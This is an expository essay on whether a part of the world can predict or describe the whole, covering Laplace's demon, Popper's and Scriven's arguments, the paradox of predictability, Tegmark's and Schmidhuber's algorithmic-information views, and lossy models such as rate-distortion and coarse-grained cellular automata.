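Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) describes an imagined intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of everything at one instant, and has enough analytical power to calculate with these data. For this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the past and the future alike. Predicting motion with Newton's laws requires velocities as well as positions, and Maynard Smith includes both when he restates the argument in the London Review of Books.

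*Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, a blog post, sums up the three grants as laws, data and compute. It calls the demon a straw man, on the grounds that Laplace's real point was that people need probability to deal with their ignorance. That is only half right. Laplace did think that no one could know enough to foresee everything, and he wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intellect. But he also believed that every event, including human choices, follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun.

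Astronomy came closest to perfect prediction. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun in early April 1759. Laplace counted this as a success, although the comet did so in mid-March. He thought that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference is our ignorance.

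Laplace then turned to probability. Suppose one of three urns, A, B and C, contains only black balls and the other two contain only white. Someone who knows nothing more should give a probability of one third that a ball drawn from C will be black. For someone who knows that A is white, the probability is one half, and for someone who knows that both A and B are white, it is one. The colour of the balls in C is the same in all three cases, and only the person's knowledge differs. Laplace used the intellect he imagined, which would never need a probability between zero and one, as a contrast with people, who do. He had no reason to consider what it was made of or where it kept its data.

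### Popper's predictor

In two articles of 1950, and later in *The Open Universe*, Popper attacked what he called "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that a predictor inside the world could forecast any event as precisely as anyone liked. Takács quotes his specification of this predictor in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. The predictor knows all the laws and can do all the relevant mathematics, but it is a physical part of the system it has to predict.

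Suppose a perfect predictor is a computer in a sealed room. At noon, it tries to predict the exact state of the room, including itself, at one o'clock.

The predictor must start from a description of the room at noon, and the obstacle is storing it. Syrakos (2023), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits Popper with the claim that a computer cannot predict its own future. He explains this partly by the shortage that Demski and Garrabrant's agent faces, because a full self-model would leave no memory for the rest of the room. Letting every bit stand for itself would describe only the present. If every bit stood for its own value at one o'clock, the description would be correct only if the memory were the same at one as at noon.

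The next obstacle is that the computer changes what it describes by recording it, as Royce's mapmaker does. Like Tristram Shandy, it can settle for describing an earlier moment, such as 11:59, and calculate forward from there. But its calculation must then include the effects of writing the description.

Calculation takes time, and everything the computer does between noon and one o'clock is among the events it has to forecast. If it works through its own future step by step, it must reproduce each of its steps, and reproducing a step takes at least one further step. So the forecast for one o'clock will not be ready before one o'clock. A faster computer has the same problem, because it also has more steps to reproduce.

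Syrakos considers a computer that could forecast itself at twice the speed of the clock. After one minute, its memory would contain its state at two minutes. That state would contain a forecast for four minutes, which would contain one for eight, and so on, so one minute of computing would reveal the computer's whole future. Syrakos concludes that this is impossible unless the computer is idle and its state never changes.

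A simple counter shows that this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a display shows the number of seconds since it started, and the code for reading it is to double that number. After 60 seconds it shows 60, which stands for 120, the number it will show after 120 seconds. The counter keeps running, yet it always correctly represents its own state at twice the elapsed time. This works because its future follows a pattern simple enough to put into the code. The argument from time applies only to a machine with no such shortcut, whose future can be found only by running it.

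Popper also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical questions undecided. He inferred that a computer could not always foresee whether it would be able to answer a question of this kind about its own information. This argument is less convincing, because a designer could make the computer answer all such questions with an error message, and the computer could easily foresee that response.

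The argument from time is more persuasive for discoveries. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) reports Popper's claim that nobody within the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. A scientist who could work out today the full content of a theory due next year would already have the theory.

### Causes that have not yet arrived

A predictor with unlimited memory and computing speed would still need data, and no signal travels faster than light. An observer's past light cone is the set of events that could have sent the observer a signal by now. It includes the sun as it was about eight minutes ago and the nearest other star as it was more than four years ago. If a solar flare begins at 11:55, nobody on Earth can see it at noon, although its X-rays may disrupt radio communication a few minutes later.

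Suppose a predictor tries to collect a complete description of its surroundings as they were at noon yesterday. By noon today, signals can have reached it from up to one light-day away, or about 26 billion kilometres. To be sure what will happen where it is at noon tomorrow, it needs data from up to two light-days away, a region with eight times the volume.

A predictor lacks a smaller share of the data it needs if it starts from an earlier state. To predict an event one day ahead from the state of the world 365 days ago, it needs data out to 366 light-days and can have them out to 365, so it lacks less than 1 per cent of the volume. Signals from the far edge of the missing shell arrive only when the event happens. Some shell is always missing unless the universe is finite and light has already had time to reach the predictor from everywhere.

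This missing information seldom spoils a forecast on Earth. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead by assuming that nothing massive is rushing towards the solar system from just beyond the region they can see. The assumption is very probably true, but Laplace's intellect would know whether it was.

### Whether determinism needs a predictor

All these limits concern what a part of the world can find out and calculate. The laws may still determine what will happen, as in the ring of switches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have tended to confuse determinism with predictability.

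Takács disagrees with this definition and thinks determinism should mean that there are laws and sufficient conditions for every event, from which someone could in principle deduce the event in advance. She considers the usual thesis too weak to be interesting, because if the universe never repeats itself, one can always say that an event of one kind leads to whatever followed it. Defenders of the usual thesis can reply that such a pairing is not a law, since it only lists what happened. If a law has to cover more than one case, their thesis is far from trivial.

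Popper concluded that prediction from within the world fails. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism*, he also concluded that a theory such as Newton's can look deterministic without giving us grounds to infer that the world is. The failure of prediction from within removes one possible argument for determinism, since nobody can confirm it by forecasting everything, but it is not evidence that the laws leave any event undetermined.

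An inside predictor can still forecast a great deal. Clairaut could calculate the comet's future without calculating his own, because the gravitational pull of him and his papers on the comet was far too small to matter. A predictor can leave itself out of the calculation, and so avoid the regress, whenever its target is well enough isolated from it.

### Forecasts that reach their targets

A predictor is no longer isolated from its target once the target learns of the forecast. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with predictions that fail because people learn of them. His example was the pollster George Gallup's prediction that Thomas Dewey would win the American presidency. He then argued that a prediction may fail even if it is kept secret.

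Scriven imagined a chooser who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option to take. The chooser knows everything the predictor knows and can work out what follows from it. If the shared information implied that the chooser would take a particular option, the chooser would discover this and take another. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. A third person watching them could do no better if the chooser knew what that person knew and wanted to prove them wrong too. With *n* options, however, the chooser can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions.

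Scriven concluded that determinism cannot mean predictability in principle, and took it to mean that we can explain a choice afterwards. But in a deterministic world, the complete state and the laws imply the choice, and his proof does not show otherwise. It shows that the chooser cannot have all this information, finish deriving the choice from it, and still have nothing preventing them from choosing differently. The derivation would have to include its own result and the chooser's reaction to it.

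A simple circuit can make a prediction false, just as a stubborn person can. In Takács's version, a superintelligent computer must predict whether a red bulb or a blue bulb will light at noon. At 11:59 it must press the button of the colour it predicts. A circuit detects the choice and lights the bulb of the other colour. The computer knows all the laws, understands the circuit and has unlimited computing power, yet its prediction is always wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

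Whether a correct prediction is possible depends on how the target responds to it. With two buttons and two bulbs, there are four possible circuits: one always lights red, one always lights blue, one lights the colour of the button pressed, and one lights the opposite colour. Only the last makes a correct prediction impossible. Even when a prediction affects the outcome, there can be exactly one correct prediction. Suppose that when a pollster announces that a candidate will win *p* per cent of the vote, some supporters stay at home and the candidate wins 66 − *p*/5 per cent. Announcing 60 produces 54, but announcing 55 produces 55. The pollster has to solve an equation with the unknown on both sides, *p* = 66 − *p*/5, as one does to find the point on Royce's road that the map shows at its own location. For the circuit that lights the opposite colour, the corresponding equation has no solution.

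### The dispute over the paradox

Syrakos and Takács disagree about what follows from the paradox. Syrakos thinks it has no bearing on determinism, and illustrates this with a row of dominoes. A heavy block can go in one of two slots. In one, it props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. You must predict what the last domino will do, but you predict "fall" by putting the block where it props the domino up, and "stand" by putting it where the domino will fall. Without the word "predict", the task is to make the domino fall while the block is holding it up, or stand with nothing to support it, and nobody would expect determinism to make that possible.

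He then gives the task to a computer that is part of the system and simulates the whole room. The simulation runs smoothly until the computer's arm is due to move the block. That movement depends on the computer's final prediction, which it does not yet have. If it guesses "fall", the simulation ends with the domino standing. If it corrects the guess to "stand", the domino falls, and the guesses alternate without end. Solving for all moments at once does not help either, because no possible course of events meets the requirement.

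Takács emphasizes self-prediction and draws on the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, who supposed that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork and argued that learning a forecast of your own decision changes your brain. In Takács's version, the laws and a person's brain state imply decision P. Reading P on a screen puts the brain in a new state, which may imply a different decision. But if the first description covered everything relevant, including the screen, it already implied that the person would read the forecast and what they would do next. If they do not make decision P, the first description never implied P. MacKay's example shows that a forecast that allows for its own effects is hard to calculate, and that in some cases no such forecast exists, but it does not show that the decision was open.

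Takács also endorses an argument from Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. If a program could always predict its own behaviour, someone could use it to build another that does the opposite of what it predicts. Takács concludes that complete prediction is impossible in principle, even for a predictor with no body. Syrakos replies that the halting problem concerns what a program will ever do, over unlimited time, and that the program's state after any given number of steps is predictable. Syrakos is right about events at a specified time, such as which bulb lights at noon. An outsider who can run the whole calculation and doesn't have to press a button can find the answer. The paradox still shares a diagonal form with Turing's proof and with Wolpert's proof about computers inside the universe.

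*The Paradox of Predictability* (2016) takes a third position, arguing that people can make a policy of acting against any prediction they hear, that this is compatible with deterministic laws, and that it makes their actions free in a practical sense. Syrakos thinks the paradox does not support free will. People do have this ability, but the circuit with two bulbs has it too, so it cannot be all that people want from freedom.

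Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "determinism". If it means that a predictor inside the world could announce every event in advance, a single circuit that does the opposite of what is announced refutes it. But the paradox is no evidence against determinism as a thesis about laws. It relies on the circuit obeying its laws without fail, because a circuit that occasionally lit the wrong bulb would let the computer be right occasionally.

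### What "outside" has to mean

A second computer in the next room could correctly predict which bulb would light by working out which button the first computer would press and inferring that the other bulb would light. This second computer is inside the same world but outside the system it predicts, and it succeeds as long as its forecast does not reach the circuit.

To stand outside its target, a predictor needs separate memory large enough to represent the target in the necessary detail. Its activity must not affect the target, or the predictor must at least be able to calculate the effect. It must also get the data early enough to use them.

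Clairaut met these conditions only in part. His papers could hold the few numbers he needed, and his work did not disturb the comet. But his data were incomplete, since nobody had yet discovered Uranus or Neptune, which also pull on the comet.

A physical predictor of the whole world cannot meet the requirement that its memory be separate from what it predicts, because all its memory is part of the world. Laplace's intellect can meet the requirement if it is outside the world, but it still has to get its data. If light or any other signal carries the data, the intellect is part of a larger system that also includes the world. If nothing connects the intellect to the world, it has the data only because Laplace stipulated that it does.

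## The view that a regular world has a short description

Laplace's intellect needed the position and velocity of every particle, and no part of the world has room for such a list. But a list is often longer than necessary. Writing out a billion zeros takes a billion bits, but a short instruction can produce them. If the world is regular enough, a part of it might hold a complete description as a recipe consisting of the laws and the initial state. Demski and Garrabrant conceded that an embedded agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions.

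### The shortest program

The algorithmic information in a description is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, compares a billion random bits with a billion zeros. A short program can produce the zeros, so they contain very little algorithmic information. The random bits contain about a billion bits of it, because no program much shorter than the bits themselves can produce them.

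A sequence can have a short program without looking regular. The digits 11001001000011111101 look like coin tosses, but they are the beginning of π in binary, and a short program can print as many more as needed. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) uses π to show when a pattern is worth assuming. Treating the digits as coin tosses takes one bit per digit, while the program for π has a fixed length, so the program is the shorter description once the sequence is long enough.

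The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the machine that runs it. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) states the theorem that switching between two general-purpose machines changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. The constant is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Someone could build a machine with the state of the universe wired into it, so that a single bit would call up the whole description. But an ordinary machine could imitate it only with a program that contained that state. The information would have moved into the machine, just as it moves into the codebook when "all down" stands for the exact state of ten switches.

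### A ring of a million cells

A simple world could be a ring of a million cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits are enough to state a rule, with one bit giving the new colour for each pattern. A fixed procedure turns a 20-bit seed into a starting colour for every cell, and the ring then runs for 1,000 steps.

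Storing the final ring cell by cell takes a million bits. Storing the recipe takes 8 bits for the rule, 20 for the seed and 10 for the number of steps, 38 in all. The recipe also needs a decoder, a program that contains the size of the ring and the procedure for using the seed and the rule. The decoder might take a few thousand bits, but it is the same for every rule and seed.

A computer without enough memory for the whole ring can also use the recipe. The colour of one cell depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and 2,001 cells at the start, 1,000 steps earlier. If the decoder can work out any starting colour separately, the computer needs to hold only those 2,001 colours. It uses them to compute 1,999 colours for the next step, then 1,997, and so on until one is left, which takes a million cell updates.

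A computer with a million bits of memory for the cells can compute the whole ring in a billion updates. The smaller computer can compute any single cell but can never hold the whole ring at once. It could still print the ring by starting again for each cell, but that would take a trillion updates.

### Tegmark's argument

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the universe may have a recipe of this kind. His argument relies on quantum theory, in which the state of a system, its wave function, can be a superposition of several alternatives, such as different positions of a particle. The Schrödinger equation determines how the wave function changes. Textbooks often add that a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random onto one alternative. In the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation, it never collapses. Every outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the wave function with its own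 copy of the observer.

Tegmark's argument has six steps:

1. Shortly after the big bang, the universe had a simple wave function that a short program could specify.
2. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle does not allow matter to be perfectly uniform and stay so. The early state was therefore already a superposition of slightly different densities.
3. Gravity and other chaotic processes amplified these differences until they were large enough to decide where galaxies, stars and planets formed.
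4. If the wave function never collapses, it is now a superposition of very different arrangements of matter. In one of them Earth forms here, and in another it forms a metre further north.
5. Large objects constantly interact with their surroundings. This produces an effect called decoherence, which prevents an observer from perceiving more than one arrangement.
6. A program for the present wave function needs only the program for the early one, the laws, and the time that has passed.

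He concludes that the wave function of the universe still contains almost no algorithmic information, although each observer sees a world that would take an enormous amount of information to describe. The elapsed time, which *Law without law* (2017) lists as a separate part of the recipe, adds very little. Even in units of the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, the age of the universe takes just over 200 bits to write.

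Tegmark uses the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endlessly intricate edges, to show how a short rule can produce something that looks complicated. The test for whether a point *c* belongs to the set starts with zero, then repeatedly squares the last result and adds *c*. The point belongs if the results don't grow without limit. *Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) works through two cases. If *c* is −1, the results alternate between 0 and −1 forever, so the point is in the set. If *c* is 1, the results run 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and keep growing, so the point is not in the set. This rule produces the entire picture of the set, even though the picture seems to contain a vast amount of information.

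The Mandelbrot set is a single picture, so it does not illustrate the branches. For these, Tegmark relies on the fact that a collection can be simpler than any of its members. "Every arrangement of a thousand switches" is a short description of 2^1,000 arrangements, yet a typical arrangement takes about a thousand bits to specify. Standish (2018), in *Why Occam's Razor*, goes further, arguing that the collection of all infinite strings of bits contains no information because it leaves every bit unspecified.

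In Tegmark's example, an experimenter called Angélica measures *n* silver atoms, each prepared so that the result is equally likely to be up or down. She writes 1 for up and 0 for down. Afterwards the wave function contains every possible list, each with an Angélica reading it, and is still easy to describe. But nearly every Angélica has a random-looking list that takes about *n* bits to specify.

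Tegmark assumes that the early state was simple, and he has some evidence for this. Cosmologists usually model the early variations in density as random, with the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. Under a further standard assumption, one function of distance describes those statistics completely. This function describes a range of possible universes, only one of which would normally be real, though in Everett's interpretation they all are.

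In *The Cosmic Void* (2021), Chen doubts that a simple law could select one complicated wave function as the initial one, and proposes that the initial state is instead a density matrix, a mathematical object that can represent a mixture of many wave functions. The law that specifies this density matrix is as simple as the usual assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. Combined with Everett's interpretation, the proposal gives a theory that allows exactly one history of the universe. Chen calls such a theory strongly deterministic. Any deterministic theory would become strongly deterministic if a further law listed the initial position and momentum of every particle, but that law would not be simple because it would need six numbers for each particle.

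The argument also works only if the wave function never collapses. Tegmark accepts that if it does, each of Angélica's measurements adds a bit to the shortest description of the universe. The same difficulty arises in Bohmian mechanics, which gives particles definite positions as well as a quantum state. *The Wentaculus* (2022) finds that in a Bohmian version of its theory, the laws determine the whole history of the quantum state but not the particles' initial positions, so a short description of the universe would leave out where the particles are. Physicists have not settled which interpretation is right, and no experiment could settle it if the rival theories predict the same observations.

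### Schmidhuber's pseudorandom universe

A single history, without any other branches, could also have a short description if what looks like chance is the output of a program. Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, imagines a universe that changes in discrete steps. An algorithm calculates each state from the one before it and some "noise", which comes from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random. The generator, the algorithm and the first state together determine everything that happens.

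Schmidhuber points out that the second billion binary digits of π look highly random even though a short program can compute them, so apparent randomness in physics does not rule out a short program that generates the world. He argues that this program should be fast as well as short, and predicts that the decays of widely separated neutrons follow a common hidden pattern. He suggests that nobody has found the pattern because nobody has looked systematically.

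The main physical difficulty comes from Bell tests. Two distant experimenters, Alice and Bob, each choose one of two settings on a device and record one of two results. The results are correlated in a way that deterministic devices could produce only if one side's result sometimes depended on the other side's setting. Under quantum theory, Alice cannot use these correlations to send Bob a message. But Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, proved that she could send one if a program produced the results and she and Bob knew a limit on its running time.

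In their procedure, Alice and Bob use settings agreed in advance for some rounds. Bob tries the programs within the time limit one by one until one reproduces every result so far. If a later result contradicts it, he moves on to the next. In the other rounds, Alice's setting carries one bit of her message, and Bob uses his current program and his result to work out which setting she chose. A schedule that the devices' program cannot predict mixes the two kinds of round. After finitely many mistakes Bob has a program that works, and if he is far enough away, he gets the message before light could have brought it. Bendersky and colleagues conclude that if nobody can send such signals, no program of this kind produces the results.

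Schmidhuber's hypothesis could survive this in two ways. The proof sets no limit on how long Bob has to search, and he can never be sure that he has finished. If the search takes longer than the universe lasts, no signal will ever arrive. The proof also assumes that Alice can freely choose the message, but in Schmidhuber's universe the same program determines her choices too. Defending the hypothesis therefore means accepting either that faster-than-light signals are possible in principle but never achievable in practice, or that the settings and the results are not independent. Neither is contradictory, but no observation supports either.

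### Which information matters

In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2001) objects that Tegmark measures the wrong kind of information. He argues that the only information relevant to physics is what an observer can perceive within one branch, which Tegmark calls apparent information. He compares the universal wave function to the Library of Babel in a story by Borges, which contains every possible book of a certain length. One sentence describes the entire library, but it doesn't help a reader find a true account of something, because the library also contains every false one.

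Tegmark can accept all this, since he does not deny that observers see a complicated world. The two men disagree partly about what counts as the world. If the world is the wave function with all its branches, Tegmark's recipe may be a complete description. If it is the one arrangement of stars and planets that astronomers map, the recipe leaves out whatever distinguishes that arrangement from the others.

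Ćirković also argues that Tegmark's hypothesis would fail if black holes destroyed information, as Stephen Hawking once proposed, or if branches could influence each other. The argument about black holes is weak, because losing information about the past does not lengthen the description of the present. For example, the law that pushes every switch down leaves a row that is very easy to describe. Ćirković notices a similar gap in the argument about branches. If a deterministic equation governed their influence on each other, the algorithmic information would stay almost the same. It would grow steadily only if real chance were involved.

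### The observer's address

An observer who has a perfect description of everything may still be unable to predict anything without knowing where in it to look. Hutter illustrates this with a string made by writing out the binary numbers in order: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. A tiny program can print this string, which contains every finite sequence of bits. If the history of the universe fits into a finite digital film, the string contains that film. But to find the film, one has to know which number it is, and stating that number means writing out the film.

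Hutter therefore adds the length of the program that generates the universe to the length of the program that finds the observer in it and extracts what the observer sees. He calls the second task observer localization, and it takes few bits in an ordinary universe. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the sun. Three more bits pick out Earth among the eight planets, and another 33 pick out one person among seven billion, which makes 111 bits in all. By comparison, he guesses that a program for particle physics and gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that.

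An address among quantum branches requires far more information, because it has to specify the result of every chance event that has left a trace. If a detector has an even chance of clicking each second, its record grows by one bit per second, and in less than two days it is longer than Hutter's whole program for physics. One detector accounts for a negligible share of the chance events in the universe. Anyone who wants to know what their own branch contains therefore needs an address that includes the information Tegmark removes from the description of the universe. Chen notes that observers in a strongly deterministic universe can still be uncertain about where they are in it.

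Under Schmidhuber's hypothesis, a complete description would not have to list the results of chance events, because a short program would generate them too. Hutter agrees that this would greatly shorten the complete theory, and points out that anyone who found the generator could predict every quantum event that now seems random.

### Running the recipe

A short program can have an enormous output. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, accepts that a program for the entire history of the universe could be short, but says that its output would not fit into any real computer's memory. Running the program might also take far too long. Tegmark replies that algorithmic information measures a program's size, not its running time. This is true by definition, but it is little help to someone who needs the program's output.

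The small computer in the ring example avoids the memory problem by calculating only what it needs, but this helps less the further back it has to start. After 500,000 steps, the colour of a cell can depend on every cell in the ring, so the method saves no memory. Similarly, calculating an event today from a start near the big bang means covering every region that could have influenced it, which is a vast part of the universe.

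Some rules allow a shortcut, such as the copying rule that made the ring of six switches repeat every six seconds. But a short rule does not guarantee a shortcut, or even that the answer can be calculated. Chen notes that there may be no general procedure that decides in finite time whether a point belongs to the Mandelbrot set. If a world's matter were laid out in that pattern, its law would fit on one line, but its inhabitants might still be unable to calculate where all the matter was.

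### Finding the recipe

No program can calculate how much algorithmic information every string contains. If one could, a program shorter than a million bits could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first that contains more than a million bits of algorithmic information. But that string could not contain so much, because this shorter program would produce it.

According to *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, a similar argument shows that mathematicians can prove only finitely many individual strings to be incompressible, although the great majority are. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a search that is still possible, in which a computer runs more and more programs in parallel and keeps the shortest that has produced the string so far. The computer may find shorter and shorter programs, but in general it cannot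 tell whether it has found the shortest.

An agent seldom needs the shortest program, since any program short enough to store will do. The greater obstacle is the time it takes to find one. Suppose someone has the finished ring and the decoder but does not know the rule or the seed. They would have about 268 million combinations to try. Checking a stretch of 60 cells is usually enough to reject a wrong combination, and takes about a million updates. At a billion updates a second, the search would take about three days. If the seed had 40 bits instead of 20, the description would be only 20 bits longer, but the search would take more than 9,000 years. Schmidhuber concedes that there is no known limit on how long it would take to find a program for the universe.

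### What compression does to counting

The arithmetic of the counting argument still holds. If each setting of an *m*-bit memory is a program with a single output, the memory can describe at most 2^*m* worlds. The recipes for the ring have 38 bits, so they cover at most about 275 billion final rings out of 2^1,000,000 possible rings.

Very few strings are much longer than their shortest program, because there are too few short programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves this by counting them. A program that saves at least *k* bits on a string of *n* bits has at most *n* − *k* bits. There are 2^(*n*−*k*+1) − 1 programs of that length or less, counting the empty one, so fewer than one in 2^(*k*−1) of the 2^*n* strings can have such a program. Fewer than a quarter of the settings of the ten-switch row can be shortened by three bits or more, and fewer than one in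 a million strings of any given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

Compression therefore works only for a narrow set of worlds. Restricting the ring to that set reduces the number of states to distinguish, just as a law does when it allows only 16 states of the ten switches. If the ring must come from one of the 2^38 recipes, 38 bits and the decoder can represent it exactly. But a scheme that must be able to represent any possible ring exactly needs a million bits, however regular the actual ring turns out to be.

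Between these extremes, the description gets longer as the number of exceptions grows. If a single cell has changed colour for no reason, the recipe gives the wrong ring, but adding that cell's 20-bit address corrects it. A thousand such cells would add 20,000 bits, still far less than a million. A part of a mostly regular world could therefore hold a complete description of that world, if the part had room for the recipe and a list of the exceptions.

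Strong determinism allows only one possible world, so no memory is needed to record which world is actual, and the counting argument does not apply. But if that world contains Everett's branches, the same argument applies to the branches. After *n* of Angélica's measurements there are 2^*n* branches, and with *m* bits of memory she can tell apart at most 2^*m* of them.

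## The view that a rough model is enough

A short program can describe a regular world exactly, but most possible worlds have no such program. A part that accepts some errors can save memory in any world. Weather forecasters, for example, work with the temperature and pressure of the air and ignore the positions of individual molecules. How much this helps depends on how much memory each error saves and which details the part needs to get right.

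### How much memory an error saves

The four memory switches cannot record all six outside switches exactly, but they can come close. If they copy four outside switches and the reader guesses the other two, the reader gets one wrong on average and sometimes both. A better code copies three switches and uses the last memory switch to record whether most of the other three are up or down. The reader assumes all three are in that position, and so gets at most one switch wrong. The average error is 0.75 switches, or 12.5 per cent of the six.

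The rate-distortion function, which comes from Shannon's information theory, gives the smallest memory that any code could need for a given level of error. For a long row of switches that are each as likely to be up as down, like fair coins, it is

R = 1 − h(D)

Here D is the fraction of switches that may be wrong in the record, up to one half, and R is the number of bits the record needs per switch. The term h(D) = −D log2 D − (1 − D) log2(1 − D) is the information in one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability D.

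| Switches wrong | Memory for a million switches |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 bits |
| 1% | 919,000 bits |
| 5% | 714,000 bits |
| 11% | 500,000 bits |
| 25% | 189,000 bits |
| 50% | None |

Allowing 11 per cent of the bits to be wrong halves the storage needed. A row of *n* switches has 2^*n* possible settings. Each stored row can stand for the roughly 2^(*n*/2) settings that differ from it in at most 11 per cent of places, so roughly 2^(*n*/2) stored rows can cover all the possibilities, and *n*/2 bits are enough to name one of them. Copying half the switches and guessing the rest takes the same memory but gets 25 per cent wrong.

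Codes approach this limit only for long rows. The small example used two bits for every three switches and got 12.5 per cent of the switches wrong. With the same memory per switch, the best codes for very long rows would get about 6 per cent wrong.

The formula implies that a part much smaller than the world can do barely better than guessing. If a memory has a millionth of the capacity of the row, its best possible record still gets 49.94 per cent of the switches wrong, compared with 50 per cent for pure guessing. A brain can have a useful picture of the universe only because some details matter far more than others. If it treated every detail as equally important, it would know almost nothing about any of them.

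### Keeping what helps to predict

Suppose a lamp will light in one second if an odd number of the six outside switches are up now. A record that copies five switches and guesses the sixth gets only 8 per cent of the switches wrong on average. But it predicts the lamp no better than chance, because the sixth switch determines whether the number of switches that are up is odd. A single memory switch that records whether that number is odd predicts the lamp perfectly, although it doesn't show which of 32 possible settings the outside switches are in.

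Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a general way to find such records in *The information bottleneck method*. Let X be what an agent observes, Y what it wants to predict, and T what it stores. The mutual information of two quantities, written I(X;T) for X and T, is the average number of bits that learning one of them tells you about the other. As *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) explains, the method looks for a T that contains as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X. One way to balance these aims is to minimise

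I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where the number β sets how many bits of memory a bit of useful information is worth. For the lamp, recording whether the total is odd takes one bit and gives one bit about the lamp. Now suppose it rains on half of all days, and a cloud sensor with two readings matches the next day's weather 89 per cent of the time. Storing its reading takes one bit but gives only half a bit about the weather, so storing it beats storing nothing only if β is more than 2.

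If Y is the future, the bottleneck keeps only what helps to predict it. Occasionally a summary can be much smaller than the observations and lose nothing relevant. But *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes that most probability distributions have no exact summary of this ideal kind, so an agent usually has to trade accuracy for memory. The agent also has to know how X and Y are related to tell what to discard. In the lamp example, an agent that had only ever recorded five of the switches could never discover that the total matters.

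### When a rough model can run by itself

A model that predicts the lamp once may not be able to keep predicting it. In the ring where each switch copies the one to its left, the number of raised switches never changes, so a model that stores only whether this number is odd can predict the lamp forever. But a model that stores only one switch's setting cannot predict that switch's next setting, which depends on a neighbour the model leaves out.

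A coarse-grained model can run by itself only if each coarse state determines the next. Ashby's five-state machine met this condition under one grouping of its states but not under another.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such groupings in cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change by a fixed local rule. They concentrated on the 256 elementary rules, the possible rules for the ring of a million black and white cells.

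Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell. They counted a coarse-graining as successful only if two procedures gave exactly the same result for every possible starting row. The first procedure runs the original rule for *N* steps and then converts the blocks into coarse cells. The second converts the blocks first and then runs a new, coarse rule for one step.

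Rule 146 shows how much simpler the coarse rule can be. It makes a cell black if the cell and both neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three. Its patterns look random. If each block of three cells becomes one coarse cell, which is black only if all three are black, the coarse row follows rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black, so black regions shrink from their edges. The coarse model has a third as many cells and needs a third as many steps, so it takes a ninth as many cell updates.

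Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the rules obtained from them by swapping left with right, black with white, or both. They suspect they lacked the computing power to find groupings for these, since there are 65,534 ways to sort blocks of four cells into two colours and about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to sort blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells with a method that abandons unworkable groupings early. They found 56 further cases in which one elementary rule coarse-grains to another, all with blocks of five or six cells.

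The figure of 240 overstates how useful rough models are, because it includes some that save very little and others that predict very little. With blocks of six cells, rule 110 has a coarse version with 63 colours in place of the 64 possible blocks. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and no procedure can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. It also has a perfectly predictable coarse version, but this tracks only whether a certain five-cell pattern is present. The rule can never produce that pattern, so any copies disappear after the start and the model stays blank.

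Rule 184, which represents traffic on a one-lane road, has a more useful coarse version. Black cells are cars, and each car moves right if the next space is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the spaces in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The resulting three-colour model distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but does not record which space in a pair a car is in.

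A coarse-graining can discard two kinds of detail. Some details make no lasting difference even to the original row. Under rule 146, for example, there are two pairs of six-cell blocks in which the difference between the paired blocks disappears after a few steps, so merging each pair loses nothing in the long run. Other details have effects that spread without limit. Changing a few cells under rule 146 can alter more and more of the fine pattern, yet the coarse row stays the same as long as the change doesn't affect which blocks of three are completely black at the start. Someone who cares only about large black regions can therefore ignore such a change, even if it affects an unlimited number of individual cells.

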